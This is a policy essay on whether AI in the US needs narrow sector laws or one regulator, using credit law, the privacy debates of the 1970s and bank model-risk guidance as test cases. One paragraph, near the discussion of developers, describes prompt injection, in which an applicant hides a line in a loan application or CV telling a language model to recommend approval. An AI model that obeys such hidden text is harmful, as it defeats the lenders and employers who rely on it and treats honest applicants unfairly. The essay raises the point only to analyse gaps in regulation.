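# Narrow laws or a single regulator for new technologies: the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a test case

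## The question and why a credit law is used to answer it

Governments regulate technology in two main ways. A narrow law, also called a sectoral law, deals with one problem or industry, whatever technology people use. A single regulator is one agency with authority over a technology in all or most of its uses. The United States has not yet chosen between them for artificial intelligence. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. In September, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) called for one federal agency over AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission*.

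The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is an example of a narrow law. It generally forbids automatically dialled or prerecorded calls to a mobile phone unless the person called has agreed to them (Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, 2026). It deals only with unwanted automated calls and gives nobody general authority over computers or speech software. Even so, in February 2024 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the act, so the act also applies to calls that use one.

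In aviation, by contrast, aircraft factories, airlines and foreign repair shops all deal with the same agency. The Federal Aviation Administration sets and enforces minimum standards for manufacturing, operating and maintaining aircraft, certifies flight crew and the airports that serve airlines, and runs air traffic control, according to its *What we do*.

Narrow laws and a single technology regulator both involve an agency. The communications regulator enforces the robocall law, and several federal bodies have had a role in credit law. The designs differ in the scope of the agency's authority, which is defined by a problem or an industry under a narrow law and by a technology under a single regulator.

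Within that boundary an agency may have up to four main powers. It can write binding rules that fill in the details of a statute's general terms, license an activity so that nobody may begin it without approval, inspect, and punish. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has all four, and Sunstein names it first among the precedents for an AI commission. Many agencies have fewer. The communications regulator can fine an illegal robocaller but has to hand the case to the Department of Justice to collect the money in court. Sunstein would give an AI commission power to make rules, investigate, demand periodic reports, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, but is undecided on licensing, the strongest power.

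The choice between narrow laws and a single regulator is harder for AI than for aircraft because AI is a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the term its standard meaning: many industries use the technology as an input, it has room for continual improvement, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. The paper's examples are the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. A single regulator for such a technology would have to deal with lenders, hospitals, schools and arms makers, most of which already have regulators. A legislature that relied on narrow laws would need a great many, and serious harms might still fall outside all of them.

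### Burt's argument

Andrew Burt's *Leave A.I. Alone* (2018), a short and clear defence of narrow laws for AI, appeared in the *New York Times* opinion section on Friday 5 January, according to DataDataData's blog post *What is the risk of AI?* (2018). Burt was a lawyer who worked around that time as chief privacy officer and "legal engineer" at the data company Immuta and was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School (SXSW conference biography, *Andrew Burt*). He was responding to two events of the previous month. Members of Congress had introduced the Future of A.I. Act, which would have set up an advisory committee, and the New York City Council had approved a task force on the city's own automated decisions. His case against broad legislation runs roughly as follows.

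1. Experts do not agree on what artificial intelligence is, and a law about something nobody can define will be a poor law. (Empirical, with a prediction attached.)
2. In the 1960s and 1970s lenders moved credit decisions onto statistical models and large computer databases, and the public reacted with fears like those about AI today. (Historical.)
3. In 1970 Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina foresaw a general regulator: "Eventually we have to set up an agency to regulate the computers." (Historical.)
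4. Congress did not regulate all computers. It passed laws for specific problems, among them the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, or ECOA. (Historical.)
5. Those laws worked. (Empirical.)
6. Legislators should therefore treat AI as a collection of separate technologies in separate sectors. (Argument by analogy.)

The difficulty in step 1 is real. Sunstein's proposal has sixteen notes on the design of an AI commission, and none defines AI. But the difficulty arises only for a statute that tries to cover everything called AI. A legislature could avoid it by giving an agency authority over a smaller class that it can define, such as the most capable general-purpose models.

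For steps 2 and 3, Burt cites Ervin's remark and a *Newsweek* cover story from the summer of 1970, "Is Privacy Dead?". These are good evidence that people were worried, but weak evidence for what step 4 suggests. The actual history is more complicated than Congress considering a computer agency and choosing a credit law instead.

The argument depends most on step 5, which has the least support. Burt calls the American approach to information technology "arguably the most successful model for regulating technology in existence", but gives no figures for discrimination by lenders before or after 1974, or for how many refused applicants came to understand why. Burt also sets aside cybersecurity as a "thorny exception". This is a large exception, because insecure software is a danger in every industry that uses computers, and one would expect narrow laws to handle that kind of problem badly.

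Burt's conclusion also changes over the course of the essay. Early on, he says that broad AI legislation is "premature", a claim about 2018 that could stop being true. By the end, he says that sector-by-sector treatment is "destined to be the most effective way" to control AI's benefits and dangers, a claim with no time limit. Only the second claim bears on what Congress should do now, and it depends on steps 5 and 6. Burt does not oppose regulation as such, and praises SR 11-7, Federal Reserve guidance on how banks should check their models, as an overlooked example of good regulation.

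### Credit scoring and the law on equal credit

The technology in Burt's example is the credit-scoring model, a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a number predicting repayment. Its rival is the loan officer who reads each application and decides. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how a lender builds one. The work starts with records of past accounts, including whether each borrower repaid. Since most people do repay, the hard part is finding enough who did not; a traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500 defaults. From the credit records and application forms the model builder can derive hundreds of candidate variables, such as the ratio of a person's debts to income, and keeps only those that best predict default. A statistical procedure then gives each variable a weight. In the simplest kind of model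 the score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is the weight on it. In most systems a higher score means a safer borrower, and the lender can approve everyone above a chosen mark.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passing mark is 100. An applicant gains 70 points for a clean repayment record and 50 for ten years in one job, and loses 15 for heavy debts. The total is 105, so the lender approves the loan. A loan officer with a fixed ceiling on debt might have refused the same person without looking at the rest of the application. The main practical difference the Federal Reserve draws between the two methods is that loan officers often apply a series of hurdles, while a score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A model also treats the same facts the same way every time, which loan officers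 do not. It is not necessarily fair, though, because it applies any bad weight to every applicant.

Scoring models are expensive to build but cheap to run, so scoring a few million applicants costs a lender only slightly more than scoring a few hundred. Large stores and finance companies began using them in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers had them. ECOA therefore became law while lenders were still adopting the models, and Burt's chronology is right on this point.

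ECOA's central provision, *Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code, forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants in any part of their dealings over credit because of sex, marital status, age, race, color, religion or national origin. It also prohibits discrimination because an applicant has income from public assistance or has in good faith used rights under the consumer credit laws. Lawyers call each of these grounds a prohibited basis. A creditor must also tell an applicant its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, the applicant has a right to the specific reasons. The creditor can either send the reasons unasked or send a notice that the applicant may ask for them within sixty days.

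The 1974 act covered only sex and marital status, and the findings Congress attached to it do not mention computers. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, religion, age and the other grounds, together with the right to reasons, effective March 1977. Burt is therefore wrong to describe the 1974 act as meant to reduce discrimination against minority groups and to help consumers understand the models. Burt also overstates the right to reasons in saying that it let people unhappy with a credit score learn how to improve it. The statute entitles a refused applicant to the reasons for the refusal, not to advice on doing better next time, though a good statement of reasons may imply such advice.

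Regulation B contains the detailed federal rules that put ECOA into effect. The Federal Reserve Board first wrote them, and Congress transferred the job to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), from 21 July 2011 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). Sunstein cites the CFPB as another precedent for an AI commission, so the agency that writes the rules for Burt's favourite narrow law is also part of the case for an AI commission. The regulation defines a credit-scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The duties do not depend on meeting that definition, because the official commentary, which the Federal Reserve reprints, states that the act and regulation apply to all methods of credit evaluation, whether by human judgment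 or by scoring system.

ECOA is a law about loans, but it can help inform a decision about AI. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg list computers as a general-purpose technology, and ECOA governs one important use of them, in lending, without governing computers in general. It has also been in force for about half a century, so there is a long record of how it has worked.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two places. In the early decades lenders built scoring models from their own experience and data, sometimes with consultants, so a law that bound the lender also bound whoever was responsible for the model. Many firms that use AI now rent it from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, and a duty on the firm that uses the model may not bind the developer. A refusal of credit is also unusually easy to regulate because it has a date, a named applicant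 and an identifiable firm behind it, and some of the harms people fear from AI have none of these. Since lending suits narrow laws so well, a poor result for ECOA would considerably weaken the case for them, while a good result would leave the harder cases open.

### What it would mean for such a law to work

There are at least seven kinds of success, and a law can do well on some and badly on others, as the robocall law illustrates. Step 5 of Burt's argument does not distinguish between them.

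Coverage concerns whether a rule reaches the people and conduct that cause the harm, including conduct with tools that did not exist when the legislature wrote it. The robocall law did well on coverage in 2024. Substance concerns whether the harm would shrink if everyone obeyed the rule. A consent requirement for automated calls clearly meets this test. Explanation concerns whether the people affected can find out who did what to them and why. Prerecorded calls must identify the caller, and ECOA's statement of reasons is a much more ambitious duty of the same kind.

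The robocall law does worst on detection and enforcement. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, some legal and some not, according to figures reported by the Congressional Research Service. The communications regulator referred nine cases to the Department of Justice between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued collection in two. Yet robocalls are easier to notice than credit discrimination. A woman who is refused a loan because she is married knows that she was refused, but she does not see how the bank treated a single man with the same income.

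Two more tests concern time. Adaptation is a regime's ability to change as technology and evasion change. Congress has twice passed further robocall laws, on false caller identification and on penalties, and callers have kept finding ways around them. Resistance to reversal is a regime's ability to keep protections when a new government or agency head dislikes them. The two can conflict, because an agency can rewrite a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, which makes it easier both to update outdated rules and to remove protections. A single regulator would have the same problem. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, after recent Supreme Court decisions, that Congress could make an AI commission independent of the President.

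The last test is how much useful innovation a regime delays or prevents. A total ban on automated calls would stop few fraudsters, since few of them obey the law, but it would stop schools from using such calls to tell parents about a snow closure. The stakes were larger in lending. The Federal Reserve reports a general belief that the savings from credit scoring widened access to credit and increased competition among lenders. If that belief is right, a regulator that held back scoring models in the 1970s until they were proven safe would have kept some people from getting loans without their ever knowing they could have had one.

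## What Congress decided about computers and credit between 1970 and 1976

Congress considered and rejected a regulator for computerised personal records, but that debate was about privacy, and mostly about the government's own files. ECOA came out of a separate effort to stop lenders refusing credit to women. Burt, however, writes that Congress faced calls for a regulator of all computers and passed targeted laws such as ECOA instead. He does not mention the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the credit law that figured in the privacy debate.

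### The proposed regulator

*Leave A.I. Alone* gives no source for Senator Ervin's 1970 remark about an agency for computers, but Ervin was fairly clearly thinking about government surveillance that year. He chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, and in January a former intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, revealed that the Army was watching the political activity of civilians. According to *Senator Sam Ervin And the Army Spy Scandal Of 1970-1971*, Pyle charged that more than a thousand undercover agents sent in reports, which analysts filed in a data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland, and that the Army gave its commanders a booklet, nicknamed the "Blacklist", of people who might cause trouble. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene* (1970) described a Justice Department computer that printed assessments of how likely each city was to riot, in volumes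 that together were eight inches thick.

Ervin was an unlikely advocate of a new agency. He often repeated a neighbour's advice to "pass no more laws, and 'peal half of those we've already got". He also opposed civil rights legislation, and some of the complaints that first drew him to privacy were about questionnaires asking federal employees their race. He was worried about government power, which he thought computers had greatly enlarged. In a 1972 article, reprinted at his request in the Congressional Record (1974), he wrote that people feared most what "men of little understanding but great zeal" might do with the technology. His staff spent three years surveying federal data banks and found 858, holding 1.246 billion records, according to Cohen (1974), in *Justice Report/Protection of Citizens' Privacy Becomes Major Federal Concern*. So the 1970 remark was probably about government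 files on citizens, and there is no sign that he had lenders' scoring formulas in mind.

An advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) seriously examined the idea of a computer regulator in 1973. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation chaired it by the end, and its members included the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, the privacy scholar Arthur Miller, two state legislators and people who had run large data systems. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, the committee published its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, that July and recommended a federal Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated systems of personal data, both public and private.

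The code rested on five principles. No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what their records contain and how the holder uses them. They should be able to correct mistakes and to stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Organisations should make sure data are reliable enough for the intended use and guard against misuse. Anyone who broke the rules would face criminal penalties and civil suits.

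The committee did not want a new agency to enforce the code. In the chapter *Safeguards for Privacy* it discussed what it called the "strongest" mechanism anyone had suggested: an independent federal agency that would register or license every automated personal data system and make the safeguards a condition of doing so. (Sweden was adopting a licensing scheme for computer registers at about this time.) The committee rejected the idea for these reasons:

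- An enormous number and variety of institutions used such systems.
- The systems differed in purpose, complexity and setting, and their possible harms came as much from those features as from computerisation.
- The committee doubted that the country needed an agency on that scale, or that the public would support one "at the present time".
- Licensing would be extremely complicated and costly, and might hold up useful applications for no good reason.

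In a footnote, the committee added that it had no objection to regulation in specific areas. It said that where a regulator already oversaw an industry, such as insurance or hospitals, that regulator might be a good one to impose the safeguards. It gave credit reporting as its example of an industry where Congress had already taken this approach.

This is close to the argument Burt made forty-five years later, but with better reasons. The strongest is the point about variety, because even officials who understood computers perfectly would have had to learn separately how records go wrong in hospitals, schools and banks. The same is true of most uses of AI. The doubts about need and public support are judgements about 1973, and they should be reassessed before anyone applies them to another technology.

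But the committee wanted one set of rules for every industry, enforced by the courts, with no central regulator. Burt treats a broad law and a central agency as much the same thing, whereas the committee wanted the first without the second, so its approach was neither a narrow law nor a single regulator.

The agency that the committee rejected would have been very large, but it would have regulated only automated personal data. The committee excluded computers that controlled traffic, helped with medical diagnosis or ran power systems from its study, because those uses needed little information about identifiable people. An AI agency with authority over power grids and medical devices would be broader than anything the committee considered.

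Congress came closer to creating a regulator in 1974. Ervin and several colleagues introduced S. 3418, a bill to set up a Federal Privacy Board. The original bill would have covered every government body and private organisation that kept a system of personal information. It would have let the board investigate violations and issue cease-and-desist orders. In September the Senate Committee on Government Operations, which Ervin chaired, sent the full Senate a much weaker version and explained the changes in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974).

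The committee had cut the bill's coverage after an argument over whether to include private companies. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted them included and pointed out that the five largest firms in the retail credit industry held files on 54 million people. Alan Westin, who had directed a National Academy of Sciences study of data banks, supported rules for government systems but thought that covering every sort of file, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, would be impractical and dangerous. Business witnesses complained of the cost, said that Congress had held too few hearings on private records, and noted that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already applied to them. The committee concluded that it had neither the time nor the evidence to write rules for private industry, so it limited the bill largely to federal agencies and to systems that others ran with federal money or under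 federal contracts.

It also replaced the board with a five-member Privacy Protection Commission, which could issue subpoenas, inspect federal systems and investigate complaints, but could only recommend remedies. Individuals would enforce their own rights, first through the agencies and then in court. The Senate Committee on Government Operations said it lacked "sufficient evidence" to give a board broad regulatory powers, and it expected companies to cooperate voluntarily. It wrote that those powers "may come in time" if voluntary reform failed, and it hoped that this prospect would make agencies take the commission's guidelines seriously.

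The administration opposed even this commission. Robert Marik of the White House budget office told Cohen that its attitude was "that we walk before we run", since imposing significant regulations on costly data systems would be a major undertaking. The Privacy Act became law on December 31, 1974. It dealt mainly with records held by federal agencies. Instead of Ervin's board, it created a temporary commission to study the subject and recommend further laws.

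Congress had therefore declined to create a regulator, but the Privacy Act was broader than the targeted laws Burt recommends. It covered tax, personnel and benefit files, as long as a federal agency held them. Its supporters did not think they had to choose between general and specific laws. When Ervin announced the hearings on S. 3418, he listed several bills on particular problems, including what he called "private credit data banks", and offered his own as general legislation alongside them. The Senate committee also wrote that a general privacy law would leave Congress free to pass specific ones on finance, health or tax.

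### Credit files and credit decisions

The Fair Credit Reporting Act fits Burt's history much better than ECOA does. Congress passed it in 1970, the year of Ervin's remark and the *Newsweek* cover. It regulates the companies, often called credit bureaus, that collect information about people and sell it to lenders, insurers and employers. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit bureau's report must give that reason and name the bureau. The applicant can then find out what is in the file and dispute any errors.

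In this case Congress did respond to large private databases with a law aimed at one industry. The HEW committee described the act as a notable exception to the general lack of legal limits on private record-keeping. In 1974, companies cited it as a reason to leave them out of Ervin's bill. This is awkward for defenders of narrow laws, because a law protecting people from one industry's files had become an argument against extending that protection to other files. Four years after Congress passed the act, the American Civil Liberties Union still thought the credit industry needed more controls.

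The Fair Credit Reporting Act mainly covers the information in a credit file. A lender with an accurate file could still turn a woman down because she was married, and ECOA addressed this problem. Women had complained of lenders who discounted a wife's income or would open an account only in her husband's name, and Congress held hearings on the subject. In the findings of the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974), Congress said that firms should make credit available fairly and "without discrimination on the basis of sex or marital status". It added that ending such discrimination would help stabilise the economy and strengthen competition among lenders.

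ECOA became law in autumn 1974 as one title of a deposit-insurance bill, separately from the privacy bills. On 11 June that year, the day Ervin announced his hearings, the Congressional Record also printed a credit-billing amendment to the deposit-insurance bill.

In October 1973 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, recommended that the ban also cover race, color, religion and national origin. Congress left those grounds out of the 1974 act but soon returned to them. In April 1975, the same month the Federal Reserve Board issued its first draft of Regulation B, the FDIC testified on a bill to widen the act. The House approved the final version of the amendments in March 1976 by 384 votes to 3, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 677* (1976).

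When the U.S. Congress sent the amendments to President Ford, White House staff collected agencies' views, and the letters indicate what officials thought the bill was for. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights wrote that there was adequate evidence that lenders refused creditworthy people because of race, color, religion, national origin or age. A draft statement for Ford to sign was meant to stress foreign boycotts, which officials feared might lead lenders to discriminate against some Americans. None of the agencies objected to Ford signing the bill, though the Commerce Department disliked punitive damages for unintentional violations.

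The duty to give reasons for a refusal had two purposes, according to a memorandum from HEW's Office of Consumer Affairs. Lenders that had to explain themselves would have an incentive to use only relevant criteria, and applicants who knew the reasons could make better use of the Fair Credit Reporting Act because they would know what to look for in their files. Critics in Congress had complained about the cost of written notices. The office replied that almost all the lenders affected already had to send a notice when they relied on a credit bureau's report, so adding a few facts would cost them very little. Burt presents the duty as a way for consumers to understand lenders' models, but the office saw it as a way to support the ban on discrimination.

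Congress also compromised on punitive damages in class actions, which are suits on behalf of many people at once. In 1973 the FDIC had proposed capping them at $50,000 or one per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever was greater. The Treasury thought that too severe. The 1976 amendments set the cap at $500,000 or one per cent, whichever was *less*. For a bank with a net worth of $1 billion, the maximum was therefore $500,000, compared with $10 million under the FDIC's proposal.

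The 1976 amendments dealt with credit-scoring models as part of a new ban on age discrimination. Applied strictly, the ban would have stopped lenders from using age in a scoring formula, but Congress allowed it if the system was empirically based and statistically sound and did not count old age against an applicant. The FDIC's chairman explained that the lender would have to base the system on its own customers' records, and that Congress had given no similar permission for income from public assistance. The statute requires only that a system be sound under the Federal Reserve Board's regulations, although the budget office told Ford that these systems would be "subject to the approval of the Federal Reserve Board", which makes the clause sound like a licensing scheme.

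This clause is the best evidence that Congress had credit scoring in mind when it wrote ECOA. By 1976 legislators knew enough about the models to say which ones could use age and on what terms. But the clause is an exception that lets lenders use a statistical method, so it hardly supports the claim that public alarm about computers produced the act. Congress seems to have thought a tested formula was less likely to treat old people unfairly than a loan officer's hunch.

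### How much of Burt's argument survives

Different committees handled the Federal Privacy Board and ECOA, and the two proposals dealt with different wrongs, so they were never alternatives. Under Ervin's bill as introduced, a bank could have collected a woman's details openly, kept them accurate and secure, shown them to her on request, and still refused her a loan because she was married. A bank that fully complied with ECOA could have kept careless or intrusive files on both men and women. Ervin's original bill had one section on lending, which would have forbidden lenders to refuse credit because an applicant withheld a Social Security number. The committee removed that section by 8 votes to 1, largely because it had conflicting evidence about the cost.

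Congress mostly put off a decision on a regulator. The Senate committee said it did not know enough, ordered a study and left open the possibility of regulatory powers later. So Burt cannot use ECOA to show that Congress compared the two approaches and found narrow laws better. The delay is a reasonable precedent for his milder claim that broad AI legislation was premature in 2018, but it gives very little support to the stronger claim that treating each sector separately is "destined to be the most effective way". The HEW committee's reasons support something like the stronger claim, but only as an argument against a central agency, since the same committee wanted common rules for every sector.

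The rest of Burt's case does not depend on what Congress intended. If ECOA worked well on credit-scoring models, it is still evidence for narrow laws, even though Congress was thinking about married women's accounts in 1974. The real history arguably makes the example better, because Congress wrote a rule against long-standing discrimination and the rule applied to a new technology without anyone having to foresee how lenders would use it.

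That argument works only where the wrong is older than the technology. Lenders discriminated before they had computers, so victims could already name what had happened to them, and Congress could forbid it without defining a computer. Secret government data banks were closer to a new problem, or at least an old one on a new scale, and the specific laws in force were not enough. The HEW committee found that the existing rules on records were scattered and limited, and that neither those rules nor the courts would protect privacy from computerised systems without new legislation.

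## What a rule attaches to: the decision or the technology

ECOA applies when a creditor deals with an applicant for credit, and the creditor's duties are the same whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network makes the decision. A technology law applies to software that meets a definition, usually of "artificial intelligence", so somebody has to classify the software before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

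Suppose a bank replaced its loan officers with a scorecard in 1976, the scorecard with a machine-learning model in 2016, and that model with a language model in 2026. ECOA would clearly have applied throughout. An AI law might have begun to apply at any of the three changes, depending on its wording.

### Defining artificial intelligence

Congress defined AI in a 2020 statute on federal research (15 U.S.C. 9401) as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Under the definition, such systems use their inputs to perceive an environment, build models from those perceptions automatically, and use the models to work out possible actions. A computerised scorecard from the 1970s arguably qualifies, because its objective is to find people who will repay, its prediction is the score, and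 it influences the real world by affecting who gets a loan. A definition this wide does little harm in a law about research, but in a law with penalties it would also cover spam filters, weather forecasts and much insurance pricing.

A narrower definition leaves out technologies that do the same damage. A legislature might limit its law to machine learning, but data scientists disagree about where that begins, and some count ordinary regression, the statistical method behind many scorecards. If the law excludes regression, a lender can keep an old scorecard that treats people as badly as a neural network would. California's 2025 law on frontier models instead used a numerical threshold, covering models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold is precise, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As developers learn to get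 the same ability from less computing, capable models will fall below it. The European Union's AI Act combines a definition of AI with duties that depend largely on how people use it.

Even the technology's name has changed. In guidance for bank examiners this November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, followed a presidential order and used "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers everything in the 2020 definition "as well as the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (OCC, 2026). Nobody could enforce a duty that applied to a technology's promise. A definition this loose is acceptable in the OCC's guidance because the guidance puts no duties on banks.

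Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has long argued that technology is rarely a good target for regulation. In her account, new technology can cause four kinds of legal problem: it can enable conduct that needs a new rule, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or make the rule pointless. The AI voices in robocalls created uncertainty about an old rule, which the communications regulator resolved by interpreting the rule, without having to define AI. New conduct is harder to address because there may be no old rule to interpret.

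### Coglianese on variety

Coglianese argued in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023) that even a perfect definition would be of limited use if the systems it covered had little in common. Hospitals use machine learning to find cancers, card companies to spot fraud, airlines to fly aircraft and political campaigns to place advertisements. One model can even do two jobs in the same company. Meta's image classifiers, for example, can flag harmful posts or pick out posts that a user might enjoy. Firms also combine algorithms and keep replacing them, and some algorithms perform differently as new data arrive.

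Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that regulators should look at the system around an algorithm, because an algorithm that nobody uses for anything important harms nobody. The federal road-safety agency similarly sets standards for car parts because of what they do in a car. He also concludes that an AI agency would need to understand machine learning, stock markets, medical devices, cars and retail pricing, which he thinks no single agency could do. He accepts that the existing agencies will have to learn a lot about AI.

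This argument is persuasive for harms like credit discrimination. Whether a lender's model is acceptable depends on default rates, the other models the lender could have used, and what counts as a sound business reason. Bank examiners already know about these things. The HEW committee made much the same argument in 1973 against licensing every data system.

But Coglianese also points out that antitrust agencies work across the whole economy. They can do so because they deal with one kind of problem, anticompetitive conduct. The variety of AI's uses is therefore a good reason not to give one agency all of AI's problems, but a much weaker reason not to have an agency for a problem that is the same in every industry. There are more problems of that kind now that many firms rent the same few general-purpose models instead of each building its own, even though the uses are as varied as ever.

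### One language model and four users

Suppose a lender, a hospital, an employer and a private person planning to break into a company's network all use the same language model. The main federal laws apply to them as follows.

| User | Main federal law | Whom the law binds | Does it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender deciding on loans | ECOA and Regulation B | The creditor | Not normally, if it only supplies the model |
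| Hospital summarising records and suggesting diagnoses | The HIPAA privacy rules; medical device law | Hospitals and companies that handle patient records for them; makers of products intended for diagnosis | Yes, if it handles the records or offers the model for diagnosis |
| Employer screening job applicants | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employers with at least 15 workers, employment agencies and unions | Rarely, though a court may treat a software vendor as the employer's agent |
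| Private person planning a break-in | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The intruder, and anyone who intentionally helps | Only if it meant to help |

Under Regulation B, a creditor is anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model does not usually take part in those decisions. A company that ran the model for a bank, set the passing score and sent back approvals would be much closer to being a creditor.

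Whether US law treats a product as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. The Food and Drug Administration regulates a company that sells a model for detecting tumours as a device maker. If a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot, the developer can usually reply that it never offered the chatbot for diagnosis. Privacy law is stricter, because a developer that processes patient records for a hospital takes on legal duties of its own, whatever else its model does.

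Employment law is starting to reach companies that sell hiring software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, a rejected job-seeker, to sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling only let the case go ahead. The developer of a language model used in such software would be a step further from the employer than Workday is.

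The would-be intruder is the hardest case for narrow laws, because it involves no creditor, patient or job applicant, and no agency examines private people's use of chatbots. Criminal law can punish the person after an attempt, but it doesn't require the developer to make the model refuse to help. Some general laws do apply to developers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and victims can sue for negligence or over a defective product. But most of these remedies come after the harm, which matters a great deal if the crime is large. California tried to act earlier with a 2025 law that required the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks.

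A defect in the model itself would cause a different difficulty. Language models can wrongly treat text in a document as an instruction. A borrower could hide a line in a loan application instructing the model to recommend approval, and a job-seeker could do the same in a CV. The lender and the employer would have the same weakness but answer to different agencies, and under ECOA or Title VII each agency could put pressure only on the firm it oversees. Only the developer could fix the model for everyone, and an agency with authority over developers could order the fix, whether or not it also licensed models in advance.

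Defenders of narrow laws can fairly reply that such a law can bind suppliers if Congress writes it that way, as it did for credit bureaus in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Banking agencies can also examine some companies that perform services for banks. The gap between users and developers therefore comes partly from how Congress drafted the statutes, and Congress could close much of it. But it would have to do so industry by industry, which would leave out private criminals because they don't belong to a regulated industry.

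### A test from banking: SR 11-7

American regulators' guidance to banks about models applies when a bank uses a "model", so it attaches to a technology but covers only one industry. This makes it a useful test, because any trouble with the definition of "model" cannot be caused by differences between industries.

Burt praised the first version, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition clearly covered credit scoring, and it also covered methods whose inputs were matters of opinion.

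The main principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with no stake in a model should examine it critically and get it changed where it is wrong. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full text that accompanied the letter, this takes incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they are separate from the model's builders and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. They also need the technical skill to find faults, and enough authority and support from senior managers to get them fixed.

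The agencies warned that users seldom question a result that favours them, so a bank should not rely on its lending department to check a scorecard that the department likes for approving many loans. An independent reviewer would examine the scorecard's data and theory, compare its predictions with actual defaults in a period that the builders had not used, and keep monitoring it once it was in use. The bank was to review each model at least once a year, and it had to do the same for models it had bought, even if the vendor had done all the work.

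This regime was sensible, but it was meant mostly to protect banks from their own mistakes. The agencies' examples of harm were financial loss, poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. A scorecard could predict defaults very accurately, pass every check under the regime and still raise a problem under ECOA, because ECOA's tests for discrimination are different.

Language models also fitted the definition badly. A language model that read an application and returned a 7 per cent chance of default produced a quantitative estimate. SR 11-7 arguably did not apply if the model wrote "decline, income too irregular" instead, although the bank might use the two answers in exactly the same way. A footnote said banks should also control such qualitative methods rigorously, but it left them outside the guidance.

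### SR 26-2 and the exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge but loosened much of the rest. They narrowed the definition of "model" to complex quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They also dropped the annual review and said they expected the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

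They also said they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. This was a real change because, according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had legal force. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

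A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes two kinds of AI from the guidance: generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as making payments. The agencies' reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve gave a further reason in her 1 May speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, saying that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She also asked whether the agencies' guidance was fit for the future.

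Because of this exclusion, a large bank that uses a conventional machine-learning model to decide on loans is within SR 26-2, but moves outside it by switching to a language model, which is harder to test and to explain. Its duties under ECOA stay the same. In a report from the spring, the OCC said that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions", as quoted in the law firm Goodwin's note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

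Commentators disagree about the footnote. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defended it, arguing that the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework but that banks still have to govern what they use. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers must now sort out the problems of AI, especially agents, by themselves. The agencies did tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything outside the guidance, including the technology the footnote excludes.

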